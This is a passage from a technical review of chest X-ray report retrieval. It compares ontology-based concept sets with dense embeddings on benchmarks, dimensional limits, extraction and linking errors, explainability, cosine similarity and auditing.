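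Wei and colleagues tested the measure by using it to search 9,928 captioned images from medical articles. When a correct result had to match the query in both imaging method and organ, 90.7% of the top five results were correct, compared with 37.6% for the text embeddings of BioMedCLIP, a biomedical version of CLIP. The test strongly favoured concept sets, because Wei and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same codes that their measure compares. BioMedCLIP's image embeddings, which don't use the captions, still scored 91.3%.

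A similar bias can arise whenever a metric and a search method share a component. *Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval* (2026) scores retrieved reports partly by RadGraph F1 and by their agreement on the labels that the program CheXbert assigns. RadGraph F1 would probably favour the concept-set search of Nützel and colleagues, which starts with a RadGraph model, and agreement on labels would favour an embedding model trained on such labels.

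These scores can also differ from radiologists' judgments. Xu and colleagues had radiologists count the clinically significant errors in 624 computer-written reports, then compared the counts with automatic scores. A good score should fall as errors rise, so its correlation with the error count should be negative. Over all the reports, the correlation was −0.183 for GREEN, the language model that lists errors, and −0.011, practically zero, for RadGraph F1. For agreement on CheXbert labels it was +0.074, so reports with more errors tended to score slightly higher.

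Agreement on labels tracked omitted findings, with a correlation of −0.503 when Xu and colleagues compared reports on the same study. Even the best automatic scores did not correlate reliably with radiologists' counts of findings reported in the wrong place or with the wrong severity. An experiment that relies on such scores can therefore detect when a search finds the right disease, but it has little power to detect when the search returns cases with the disease on the wrong side of the body.

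### Searching for two findings at once

Many searches combine conditions, and Erez and colleagues built the CXR-Retrieve benchmark to test how well models handle them. It has 145 text queries over 5,159 X-rays. Ten queries name one finding, 45 name two, and 90 ask for one finding without another, such as "edema and no consolidation". CheXpert labels determine which images match each query. CXR-CLIP did far worse on the pairs and the negated queries than on single findings.

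The drop on pairs is partly due to scarcity, since half of the pairs have fewer than 50 correct images (less than 1% of the collection). Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the negated queries, which many images satisfy because a blank label counts as an absence.

Training CXR-CLIP on clinical statements raised its score on negated queries from 20.0% to 42.0%, but most of this gain did not require the special training method. When Erez and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same short captions with CLIP's ordinary loss, it reached 35.5%. Drawing compatible captions together added 1.6 points, and pushing contradictory ones apart added another 4.9. A version that saw only single-finding captions during this training, and so no negations, still reached 34.0%. CXR-CLIP had learned from full reports, and much of its trouble seems to have been with short queries in general. Rewording the queries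 from "A and no B" to "an image with A but without B" raised its original score from 20.0% to 25.8%.

The results also depend heavily on how blank labels are counted. When Erez and colleagues required a confirmed absence of the second finding, CXR-CLIP's score fell to 5.3% and the trained model's to 8.6%. Roughly four in five of the trained model's "correct" results on negated queries therefore had no confirmed absence. But the stricter rule undercounts correct results, because radiologists often don't mention what is normal, so many blanks are real absences. The true figures probably lie between the scores under the two rules.

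CXR-Retrieve can't show whether concept sets or dense embeddings work better, because it tests searches for images by text and a concept-set search needs reports. If researchers supplied the reports behind the images, the concept-set search's score would depend on how well it reproduced the labels CheXpert extracted from those reports, and looking up the labels would score 100%.

### How many different answers an embedding can give

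*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits which sets of documents a search can return. Some searches might therefore fail however well engineers train the embedding model.

Suppose an archive holds four reports, each search returns two, and the embeddings have only two dimensions. Each report is then an arrow on a flat page. Place the arrows a quarter turn apart in this order: left pneumothorax, left pneumonia, right pneumonia, right pneumothorax. A query is also an arrow, and it returns the two reports closest to it in angle, which are always neighbours. It can therefore return the two left-sided reports, the two pneumonias, the two right-sided reports or the two pneumothoraces. It cannot return the other two possible pairs, left pneumothorax with right pneumonia and left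 pneumonia with right pneumothorax. Rearranging the arrows only changes which pairs cannot be returned. In three dimensions, the arrows can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a query can return any of the six pairs.

For n documents and result sets of size k, there are C(n, k) possible sets. Weller and colleagues require every relevant document to outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, where γ is called the margin. Queries that return different sets must then point in clearly different directions, and only so many clearly different directions fit into d dimensions. Counting them gives

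d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a margin of 0.1, a search of 100,000 reports would need at least 10 dimensions to be able to return any possible pair of reports, 42 for any set of ten, and 2,334 for any set of a thousand. The joint space for X-rays and impressions from CXR-BERT's training has 128 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

These are minimums, and the practical requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues used no text and had a computer adjust the vectors directly to try to make every pair of documents retrievable. With 45 dimensions, this stopped working at about 600 documents. By extrapolation, 512 dimensions would be enough for about 500,000 documents and 1,024 for about 4 million, but only when each search has to return just two documents.

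Weller and colleagues then wrote a version in plain language, called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. The best embedding model found only 18.9% of the right answers in its top 100 results. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, found 93.6%. But when they replaced the things people like with synonyms in a smaller version of the test, BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, compared with 39% for the embedding model Qwen3.

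Concept sets could in principle combine the strengths of BM25 and dense embeddings. A concept set is in effect a list of 350,000 values, one for each SNOMED CT concept and nearly all zero, so it has far more dimensions than any dense embedding. Because synonyms share a code, it should also still work after the change in wording that made BM25 fail, provided the linking step recognises the synonyms. Weller and colleagues didn't test this kind of search.

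### Whether the limit matters in a clinical archive

The dimension limit doesn't explain most of the failures on LIMIT. When the computer could choose the vectors freely, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 people who supply all the answers. Yet on a version of the test with only those 46 people, the best model, with 4,096 dimensions, found 54.3% of the right answers in its top two results.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured the two problems separately on 20 datasets. They left the document embeddings unchanged and used the known right answers to calculate a good embedding for each query. On nearly every dataset, these query embeddings could find at least 95% of the right documents. The query embeddings that trained models produced rarely found more than 50%, and often found less than 25%. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, Qwen3 answered its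 training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the answers to new ones. A model that keeps many vectors per text and matches them one by one found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues concede that better training might narrow the gap, but their results make turning a query into an embedding the more likely bottleneck.

The main exception was TREC-COVID, a collection of articles on COVID-19, where the typical query has 529 relevant documents. Theory also predicts trouble with large result sets. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a search must be able to return every set of k documents, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions the embedding has. For sets of a thousand this is about 0.016, so no embedding can reach the margin of 0.1 used in the calculation above. The number of dimensions needed to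 come close to the best margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the archive. For an archive of 100,000 reports, going from sets of ten to sets of a thousand raises this number fiftyfold. Making the archive ten times larger raises it by only a quarter for sets of ten.

This could be a concern for cohort building, where result sets are very large. In the Boston archive, each CheXpert label is positive for about 45,000 images on average. But these theorems are about being able to return every possible set, while researchers ask for patients who have something in common, and a few dimensions can be enough for that.

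Suppose an embedding had one number for each of the ten findings in CXR-Retrieve, +1 if the finding is present and −1 if it is absent. The query "edema and no consolidation" would be +1 for edema, −1 for consolidation and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the query by a report's embedding entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 if the report matches and 0 or −2 if it doesn't. The report embeddings all have the same length, so every match ranks above every non-match, whether there are five matches or 50,000. Ten dimensions would be enough for all 145 queries, so CXR-CLIP's poor scores can't be due to a lack of dimensions.

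The limit probably isn't what holds dense embeddings back in searches by finding, side and severity. In the example with four reports, hardly anyone would search for the two impossible pairs. Weller and colleagues expect the limit to matter more as users add instructions and logical operators that join previously unrelated documents. A clinical example might be a search for patients who meet any of a dozen separate criteria for a trial. A hospital could avoid the problem by running one search per criterion and merging the results.

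### The test that would decide the question

A decisive test would run both methods on the same reports, use current embedding models, and have radiologists grade the results. It should include the concept sets of Nützel and colleagues, a radiology embedding model such as QureRadEmbed, a strong general-purpose model, and BM25 as a low-compute baseline. The queries should cover single findings, negations, left versus right side, and some diseases that appear in only a few reports. Researchers would need to set the concept weights and any instructions to the embedding models in advance, so that every method had the same information about the task.

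Radiologists would grade the results without knowing which method had found them. They should grade disease, location and severity separately, because a single grade would again hide the choice between the two lower-left impressions and the two pneumothoraces. With 100 queries, four methods and ten results per method for each query, they would have at most 4,000 pairs of reports to grade. At half a minute per pair, this would take one radiologist about 33 hours. A second radiologist would have to grade at least some of the pairs to show how far radiologists agree.

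Grading the top ten results would be enough to show which method is better for similar-case search, but not for cohort building, where missed patients matter most. For a few of the queries, radiologists would also have to read a random sample of the reports that no method returned and count the matches.

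## How much a list of shared concepts explains

Advocates of concept sets value them for more than the cases they find. Nützel and colleagues describe their sets as transparent, and recommend the method where interpretability is essential. A doctor who asks why an old report came back can read a list of the concepts it shares with the new one, such as "pneumothorax" and "left". The claim that this list explains the match rests on four assumptions:

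1. The codes reflect what each report says.
2. The score depends only on the codes.
3. A reader can follow how the codes produce the score.
4. Following the score shows whether the retrieved case is clinically relevant.

Each assumption can fail while the others hold. A formula can be readable but use the wrong codes, and a reader can correctly understand why a case scored high even though that case doesn't help with the current patient.

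### Where the codes come from

An ontology supplies the codes, but neural networks determine which ones a report gets. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2024), in *RadGraph-XL*, tested several networks as the basis for the extractor that Nützel and colleagues use. The best one, which they released, was a fine-tuned CXR-BERT. The concept-set search therefore uses a version of CXR-BERT to extract phrases, even though it outperformed CXR-BERT at search. SapBERT then links each extracted phrase to a code by cosine similarity.

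Nobody can see why CXR-BERT marked a pneumonia as absent, but a doctor can check that label against the sentence it came from. SapBERT's choice of code can be checked the same way. How much checking the results need depends on how often they are wrong.

Delbrouck and colleagues had two radiologists mark the entities and relations in each of 2,300 reports, with a judge to settle disagreements. They added the 600 reports from the original RadGraph, trained the extractor on most of the collection and tested it on 290 reports:

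| What the extractor has to find | F1 |
|---|---|
| Body part, present | 0.93 |
| Observation, absent | 0.90 |
| Observation, present | 0.85 |
| Observation, uncertain | 0.77 |
| Body part, absent | 0.53 |
| Relation "located at" | 0.75 |
| Relation "modify" | 0.74 |
| Relation "suggestive of" | 0.58 |
| All relations together | 0.74 |

The score for absent observations is encouraging, since embeddings often handle negation poorly. The low score for absent body parts matters less than it seems, because Nützel and colleagues override many of those labels with their own rule. But that rule applies a negation to every related entity, so a wrong relation can negate the wrong body part.

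The test set includes CT and MR reports, which are longer than chest X-ray reports. On an older test of 100 chest X-ray reports, training on the larger collection brought no improvement. The new model and the original RadGraph model both averaged 0.862 over the entity labels.

These figures probably overstate the errors that would matter to a search. An entity counts as correct only if the extractor finds exactly the right words and gives them the right label. The two radiologists agreed on only about 54% of the chest X-ray annotations. Annotators had to decide, for example, whether "right" in "right lung base" modifies "lung" or "base", but a search would return much the same reports either way.

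A small reader study found fewer serious mistakes. Delbrouck and colleagues ran the extractor on 20 ultrasound reports about blood clots in deep veins, a type of report it had not seen in training. A radiologist found five critical errors among 265 entities and called another four entities imprecise. Two of the critical errors are debatable. The extractor marked "loss of phasicity" (phasicity is the normal variation of blood flow with breathing) and "loss of normal response" as present, and the radiologist wanted them marked as absent. Which label is correct depends on whether the convention is to mark the loss, which is present, or the normal finding, which is absent.

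An error rate of about 2% would be good, but the study had one reader and 20 reports. Nützel and colleagues, who had worked with the extractor on chest X-rays, write that models such as RadGraph-XL "still fail even the most basic cases".

### How errors add up

If the extractor and linker together get each concept right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, all the concepts in a ten-concept report will be right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For a report with 28 entities, the average Jain and colleagues found in the Boston archive, the figure is 5%. At the reader study's rate of critical errors, it would be 59%, not counting linking errors. Real errors tend to cluster in badly worded reports, so the share of reports with no errors would be somewhat higher than these calculations suggest.

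A search can tolerate many of these errors. If two reports describe the same ten findings in different words, and each code in each report has a 90% chance of being right, both reports will have the right code for a given finding 81% of the time. As long as the wrong codes don't match each other, the average score is 0.81 instead of 1, which would still rank the matching report well above most of the archive.

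An error in assertion status lowers the score more. The query "lower left pneumothorax, no pneumonia" should score 1 against a report with identical wording. If the extractor marks the pneumonia in that report as present, the query and report share three elements, each has one the other lacks, and they contradict each other on pneumonia. The score drops to 3 / (3 + 1 + 1), or 3/5, the same score a report of a patient who really had pneumonia would get.

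Consistent errors don't change the score. If SapBERT always links "effusion" to the same wrong code, any two reports of an effusion still match and get the same score as they would with the right code. The doctor would see a strange name in the list of shared concepts, and someone who searched by the correct code would miss both reports.

### How often the linker is wrong

Liu and colleagues tested how accurately SapBERT matches names to concepts in several collections. On three that contain only diseases or only chemicals, the top-ranked concept was correct for 92% to 97% of names. On MedMentions, a set of research abstracts labelled with concepts from across the UMLS, the top-ranked concept was correct for only 51% of names, and the correct concept was among the top five for 74%.

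Linking accuracy on radiology reports could fall anywhere between these results. The reports' entities include vague words such as "small" and "base", which are harder to link than the name of a disease. But Nützel and colleagues restrict the candidates to SNOMED CT and a few semantic types, which should remove many wrong ones. They don't report how often their links are correct.

A hospital could instead give the job to a large language model. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on finding the medical concepts in hospital discharge summaries and giving the SNOMED CT code for each. Without code lookup, the models invented 11% to 19% of the codes they produced. The best F1 was 61%, compared with 77.6% for KIRI, a dictionary-based program that had won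 an earlier contest on the same documents. Many of the invented codes were for abbreviations of blood tests, which chest X-ray reports seldom contain.

When the models had to choose from five existing codes that a search returned for each phrase, they almost stopped inventing codes, but F1 fell to between 19% and 23%. The search compared general-purpose embeddings of the phrase and the concept names. If the right concept wasn't among the five results, the model could not choose it.

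These results need some caution, partly because newer models exist. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used the company's software to add to the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their product, so they don't count its score of 90% as a fair result. The additions may also have helped KIRI, because they retrained it on documents annotated in the same way, while the language models saw no training examples.

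In a second measurement, university researchers Lamarche and Zouag (2026), in *UMCR*, tested KIRI on the contest's original annotations and obtained an F1 of 0.55. The scoring rules differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the first, but a gap this large suggests that a linker's measured accuracy depends heavily on who wrote the reference annotations. The team's own system, in which a language model explores the ontology in up to eight steps per phrase, scored 0.35 on the same notes and averaged 0.51 over 11 collections of medical text.

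The pipeline of Nützel and colleagues cannot invent codes, because SapBERT picks from a stored list. Its mistakes are real codes for the wrong concept, as when "base" means the base of the lung but receives the code for something else. These mistakes can be harder to catch automatically than invented codes. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a simple program can reject most invented codes, but a valid code for the wrong concept will pass.

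The choice of linker also affects how many concepts a set contains. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) ran two widely used linkers, MetaMap and scispaCy, on questions from medical exams. MetaMap found an average of 116.5 concepts in questions of about 117 words, twice as many as scispaCy.

Finding more concepts did not mean that a higher share were correct. The team checked the links for 40 answer options by hand and judged 35.6% of MetaMap's correct, compared with 46.7% of scispaCy's. Some of the rest were wrong, and others were accurate but too general to be useful. However, MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, while scispaCy did so for 36. When a formula compares the sets of concepts in two reports, each extra code that appears in only one of them can lower the score. Two hospitals with the same archive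 and formula could therefore get different rankings if they used different linkers.

None of these texts was a chest X-ray report. Radiologists use a narrower vocabulary than exam writers or doctors who summarise a hospital stay, so a linker may do much better on their reports. But the evidence doesn't justify accepting the codes without checking them.

### Checking the score by hand

Once the codes are fixed, the score is as transparent as its advocates claim. The formula uses only the codes, their assertion statuses, the weights and the synonym links, so an explanation can cover everything that affects the score.

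The arithmetic also lets a doctor calculate how much an error changed the score. Suppose a query and a result have eight codes each and share six of them, for a score of 6/8, or 0.75. If the doctor sees that one of the shared codes came from a word misread in both reports and removes it, the score becomes 5/7, or about 0.71, and the reports still match. With an embedding, the doctor could delete the word and run the search again, but couldn't tell from the new cosine how much of the change came from losing the finding and how much from altering the sentence.

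Shared concepts are only part of this calculation. Two results may each share the same three codes with a four-code query. If the first result has four codes in all, it scores 3/4. If the second has twelve, it scores 3/12. A reader who saw only the shared codes would see the same explanation for two very different scores. To explain the score, a search screen also has to show the unmatched codes from both reports and any weights, contradictions and synonyms.

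The doctor can also spot a wrong code only in a report that the search returns. If SapBERT gives a rare disease the wrong code in one report, that report may drop from first place to ten-thousandth, and nobody will look at its list of concepts. The list therefore helps the doctor find false matches much more than missed ones, which is a serious limit for someone building a cohort.

### How much there is to read

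Anyone who understands fractions can follow the formula, but a report with 28 entities produces a long list of codes. Nützel and colleagues look up each entity twice, once alone and once with its modifiers, which could give up to 56 codes, though some will be the same. A doctor who wanted to verify one match in full might still have to read several dozen codes for each report, which could well take longer than reading the reports.

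The double lookup also makes a finding count for more in the ranking if it takes more words to describe. Suppose each word in "right pleural effusion" gets a code, and the whole phrase gets one more. "Pneumothorax", a single word, gets only one code. A query for both findings then has five codes. With all weights at 1, a report that mentions only the right pleural effusion scores 4/5, and one that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 1/5. The effusion counts four times as much, although the pneumothorax may be the more urgent problem.

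Setting the weight of body parts to zero would reduce this imbalance by removing "right" and "pleural", which would make the scores 2/3 and 1/3. A designer can find this flaw by reading the codes and can predict what the new weight will do. This is a benefit of the method, though a doctor with a patient waiting is less likely to notice the flaw.

### What the score leaves out

A doctor who understands a report's score knows why the report ranked where it did. Whether the case is relevant also depends on information in the report that the set of codes leaves out.

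Normal findings are one reason a report can share many concepts with a query and still describe a different disease. A report may include a standard list of normal findings, such as a normal heart size and intact bones. Suppose a query has eight such statements and a pneumothorax. One candidate has the same eight statements and a pneumonia, and scores 8 / (8 + 1), or 0.89. Another has the pneumothorax but only three of the normal statements, and scores 4 / (4 + 5), or 0.44. The report of the wrong disease ranks first, and its list of eight shared concepts makes it look like a good match. Preference weights don't help if the normal statements are negated diseases, because "no effusion" and "effusion" have the same semantic type. RadSEM avoids much of this problem by giving abnormal findings nine times the weight of normal ones.

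A flat set can also fail to record which modifier belongs to which finding, so two reports may get the same score even if the sides of an effusion and a pneumothorax are swapped between them. A designer could add the extracted relations to the set, but at an F1 of 0.74 they are the least reliable part of the extractor's output. If that figure were the chance of attaching each modifier correctly, all the modifiers in a report with three would be correct only 41% of the time.

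Exact matching also handles sizes poorly, as it does other differences of degree. This may not matter much for chest X-rays. Delbrouck and colleagues found 96 measurements in 500 Stanford chest X-ray reports, compared with 1,421 in 500 reports of abdominal and pelvic CT scans from the same hospital. Experiments on chest X-rays could therefore make concept sets look better than they would be for CT, where doctors follow the growth of tumours and nodules. The extractor also misses some measurements. It found 78% of those that belonged to findings marked as present.

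Change over time is just as hard to represent. A shrinking effusion suggests recovery, while a growing one may need draining. A set might contain a code for "increased" or "decreased", but if the report listed several findings, a reader couldn't tell which had changed. Some reports give only a comparison, such as "No change since the previous study", which could describe a healthy chest or a severe pneumonia. Nützel and colleagues note that nobody can label such a report conclusively from its text. Neither a concept set nor an embedding can recover the missing information without the earlier report.

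A set that keeps negated codes can distinguish a finding the radiologist ruled out from one the radiologist never mentioned, but the formula doesn't always use this distinction. Only a negation in the query counts as a contradiction, so for the query "lower left pneumothorax and pneumonia", a report of a lower left pneumothorax scores 3/4 whether it rules out pneumonia or never mentions it. The shared concepts are also the same in both cases, even though the patient doesn't match the query if pneumonia was ruled out and might match if it wasn't mentioned.

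Finally, some of what makes a case relevant may not be in the findings. A small left pneumothorax can remain briefly after a surgeon removes a chest drain, or it can appear without warning in a healthy young man. The two X-ray reports may list identical findings even though the patients need different care. Yang and colleagues leave the Impression out of their score because it can combine what the image shows with the patient's history and current condition. A doctor who wants to know how similar patients fared has to open their records.

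A list of concepts is most useful for quickly rejecting bad matches. A reader can see in a moment that a result describes the wrong disease or the wrong side of the body. Confirming that a result is a good match takes much longer, and the list alone is seldom enough.

### Explaining an embedding after the fact

The same four questions should be asked about explanations of embedding searches. An embedding model processes the whole report, so no extractor can drop a finding before the comparison starts. But nobody can list what information the embedding kept. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, by Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), reviews methods for investigating this, and notes that several lines of evidence suggest text-similarity models take too little account of negation. The word "no" in "no effusion" may have almost no influence on the score, even though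 the model processed it.

One family of methods, called attribution, divides the similarity score among pairs of words. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, start with a neutral text made of filler tokens and blend it step by step into the real one. At each step they measure how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each token, and then they average the measurements. They do this for both texts and multiply the results, which gives a contribution Aᵢⱼ for every pairing of token i in one text with token j in the other. The contributions add up to the score:

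s = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

In one example, two sentences about coffee have a similarity of 0.82. The method shows that the model related "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. Many contributions are negative, so the method can also show which words lowered the score.

This explains more than a heat map that highlights important words, because the contributions account for the whole score. An approximate version works on ordinary search models, but the exact version requires changing the model. Möller and colleagues had to shift the embeddings, replace cosine similarity with the dot product, and retrain the model. Their best adjusted model agreed with human similarity ratings slightly less well than its unadjusted counterpart (85.9 against 87.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect).

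Adding up to the right total is also a weak guarantee, because countless tables add up to 0.82 and a different choice of neutral text could produce a different one. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method they reviewed is guaranteed to be faithful, and suggest using several as independent pieces of evidence.

The greatest difficulty for a reader is the number of word pairs. A search screen would probably show only the strongest few. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for many sentence pairs this total was badly wrong. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, they needed at least 78% of all pairs. Two chest X-ray reports of 111 words each have more than 12,000 word pairs, 78% of which is about 9,600. The percentages come from single sentences and may differ for full reports,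 but nobody could read even a tenth of that many pairs, whereas a list of several dozen codes looks manageable.

Möller and colleagues write that their method can show which pairs are relevant, "but not why". If "left" in one report and "right" in the other contributed +0.03, a doctor couldn't tell whether the model had treated the two sides as the same or had matched the words because both describe a side.

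### Building the explanation into the search

Some designs avoid after-the-fact explanation by matching words directly. ColBERT, a search model from 2020, keeps one embedding for every token instead of one for the whole text. For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the candidate, then adds up these similarities to get the score. A screen can show which pairs produced the score, one per query token.

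The pairs can still mislead, because ColBERT's network mixes information from the surrounding words into each token's embedding before comparing them. Opitz and colleagues warn that an embedding at the position of a word no longer stands for that word alone. If a screen links "effusion" in the query to "effusion" in a report that says "no effusion", the reader cannot see how much the "no" has altered the second embedding, whereas a wrong status in a concept set is visible.

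In another approach, each number in the embedding is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text. A radiology version might ask "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is it on the left?" The result would resemble a concept set, with questions in place of codes. According to Opitz and colleagues, such embeddings don't yet appear to perform as well as ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that works for every text.

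Newer work attaches explanations to parts of a dense search. *IMRNNs* (2026) describes a small add-on that adjusts the embeddings for each query and traces the adjustments back to keywords. Because the keywords correspond to operations that changed the ranking, they are more faithful than an explanation made up afterwards. However, they explain only the adjustment, and the ranking also depends on the original embeddings. *Xetrieval* (2026) uses several views of each document to learn sparse features that people can describe in words. As with other sparse autoencoders, how much these features explain depends on whether the search ranks by them and whether their descriptions are accurate.

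### Whether a cosine score means anything

A more basic objection is that the cosine may not measure similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model represents each user and each film as a list of numbers. It predicts a user's interest in a film by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

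Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, so they seem unrelated. If we multiply the first number of every film by 3 and divide the first number of every user by 3, the two changes cancel out and all the predictions stay the same. But the films are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Doing the same to the second number instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, all three versions fit equally well, so the same two films can come out as similar, unrelated or opposite.

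Steck and colleagues proved that this happens in linear models trained with one common kind of regularisation, a penalty on the model's parameters meant to prevent overfitting. With a second common kind, the cosines are unique but not necessarily good measures of similarity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks such as CLIP and CXR-BERT, but don't demonstrate any.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies in how the models were trained. This is a good answer for CLIP, which scales every embedding to length 1 before calculating the training loss. Stretching one of the numbers would change the cosines and therefore the loss, so the different versions are no longer equivalent in training.

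Contrary to the accompanying proof, rescaling can sometimes leave a full set of film embeddings at length 1. The two films above, scaled to length 1, are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first number by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8. With thousands of embeddings pointing in many directions, a rescaling is very unlikely to preserve every length, so the gap in the proof shouldn't matter for CLIP in practice.

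Bouhsine accepts that the warning holds for models trained on unscaled products, and that scaling the embeddings afterwards doesn't fix them. A hospital buying an embedding model should therefore ask whether it was trained with cosine similarity. If it was, the result of Steck and colleagues is not a reason to call its scores arbitrary.

A doctor who sees a set score of 0.75 can check which codes kept it from reaching 1. A cosine of 0.75 means only that the two embedding vectors are about 41 degrees apart.

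## Auditing and correcting a retrieval system, and what the law asks

An audit often starts with a complaint about one result. Suppose a radiologist searches for "left pneumothorax, no effusion", and the first result reads "No longer any left pneumothorax. No effusion." The result is wrong because that patient's pneumothorax is gone. How the system compared the query with the report determines what an auditor can learn about the error and how easily they can fix it.

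### Tracing the error through concept sets

The auditor first lists the codes for both reports. If each finding and each side gets one code and all weights are 1, the query's set is {left, pneumothorax present, effusion absent}. The system has stored the same set for the retrieved report, which explains its perfect score. By comparing the set with that report's sentences, the auditor can easily see that the extractor missed "no longer any" and marked the pneumothorax as present.

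The obvious repair is to change that one code, but this doesn't go far enough. Under the negation rule of Nützel and colleagues, "left" has to change as well, because it no longer has a positive observation attached. If the auditor corrects the extractor's output and reruns the later steps, "left" becomes absent too:

| Report | Codes shared with the query | Larger set difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
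| Wrong result, as stored | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong result, one code changed by hand | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Wrong result, status corrected and later steps rerun | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Another report, "left pneumothorax" | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

After the quick repair, the recovered patient still ties with a patient who has a pneumothorax. The patient with the pneumothorax ranks first after the full rerun. An auditor should therefore correct an error at the step where it arose and rerun every later step.

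If the linker had chosen the wrong code, the auditor could read the 128 SNOMED CT entries that SapBERT retrieved for the phrase. If the right concept ranked a close second, a manual override for that phrase may be enough. If the filter on semantic types removed the right concept, the designer has to change the filter. If the concept isn't among the 128, SNOMED CT may have no entry for it, or SapBERT may have failed to match the wording to it.

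The auditor should also search the archive for "no longer any" and check the stored status in each report, because the extractor may have made the same mistake hundreds of times. None of this shows why the extractor's neural network overlooked the phrase. A programmer could add a rule that treats "no longer any" as a negation, but the rule would misread "no longer any doubt about the pneumothorax", so the programmer would need to test it on other reports first.

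### Tracing the same error through embeddings

If an embedding search ranked the same report first, the auditor needs the exact model version, the query as the model received it, and the archive as it stood that day. With these, they can reproduce the cosine similarity and confirm what the system computed, but this doesn't show which words mattered.

The neighbouring results give a first clue. If many of the top fifty reports are negative for pneumothorax, the model probably handles negation badly in general. If only this one is, its unusual wording may explain the error.

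Controlled edits give better evidence. The auditor deletes "no longer any" from the report, embeds it again and compares the new cosine with the old one. They also make an edit that shouldn't matter, to see how much the cosine moves. If deleting the negation raises the cosine from 0.91 to 0.92, while a harmless rewording elsewhere lowers it to 0.88, the model is responding more to style than to whether the patient has the disease. Swapping "left" for "right" tests laterality the same way.

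Such a test shows how the model responds to one edit in one report. It can't show that the model would handle "resolved" or "has cleared" any better. Edits can also create reports that no radiologist would write. If a program changes "left" to "right" in one sentence but leaves a left-sided chest drain in the next, the model may respond differently than it would to a real report.

The embedding has no single number that engineers can change from "present" to "absent". The hospital could hide this report from this search, but that would fix nothing else. It could add a program that extracts assertion statuses and removes contradictory results, but that would bring back the extractor and its errors. Or engineers could train the model on more negations and embed the archive again. Retraining could fix the fault in every report at once, including wordings that no one wrote a rule for. But it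 also changes every other ranking, and QureRadEmbed's training showed that a model can get better at telling left from right while getting worse at a test of size. The engineers would therefore have to repeat all the old tests before calling the fault corrected.

A single wrong result is clearly easier to audit with concept sets than with dense embeddings, because the auditor can find the faulty code and predict what correcting it will do. Neither method flags the relevant reports it missed.

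### Auditing thousands of results

Explaining one result doesn't show how often the system goes wrong. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen results and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate would pass the check 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If that system returned 5,000 results a day, about 50 would be wrong.

Auditors can study embeddings statistically without knowing what the numbers mean. A program can reverse a negation in thousands of reports, rerun the searches, and count how often the reversed reports drop in the ranking. It can break the counts down by disease, hospital or report length. The same program works on concept sets, where it tests the extractor, the linker and the formula together.

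Some faults appear only in such counts. Obaido and colleagues recommend testing contrastively trained models on data from other periods, sites, scanners and demographic groups. They warn that the choice of training pairs can cause shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. In a search engine, the shortcut might be the hospital's writing style or, for images, the make of scanner.

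To check for this, an auditor could take all the reports of one finding and count how many of each report's ten nearest neighbours come from the same hospital. Suppose hospital A wrote 60% of the pneumothorax reports and hospital B wrote 40%. If the hospital made no difference, a report from A would have about six neighbours from A, and a report from B about four from B. If the averages were instead nine and eight, the search would be strongly favouring reports from the same hospital.

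The auditor should count within one finding because hospitals treat different mixes of disease. Even then, one hospital may see larger pneumothoraces than the other, so the auditor might also have to match reports by severity for a fair comparison. To judge whether chance could explain the excess, the auditor can shuffle the hospital names among the reports many times, repeating the count after each shuffle. Published counts of this kind for clinical report search are hard to find, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

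Concept sets could have the same bias. Shared normal findings can raise the score of a report of the wrong disease. If each hospital has its own template for normal findings, these matches will favour reports from the query's own hospital. An auditor could read a hundred lists of shared codes without suspecting that the ranking depended on the template.

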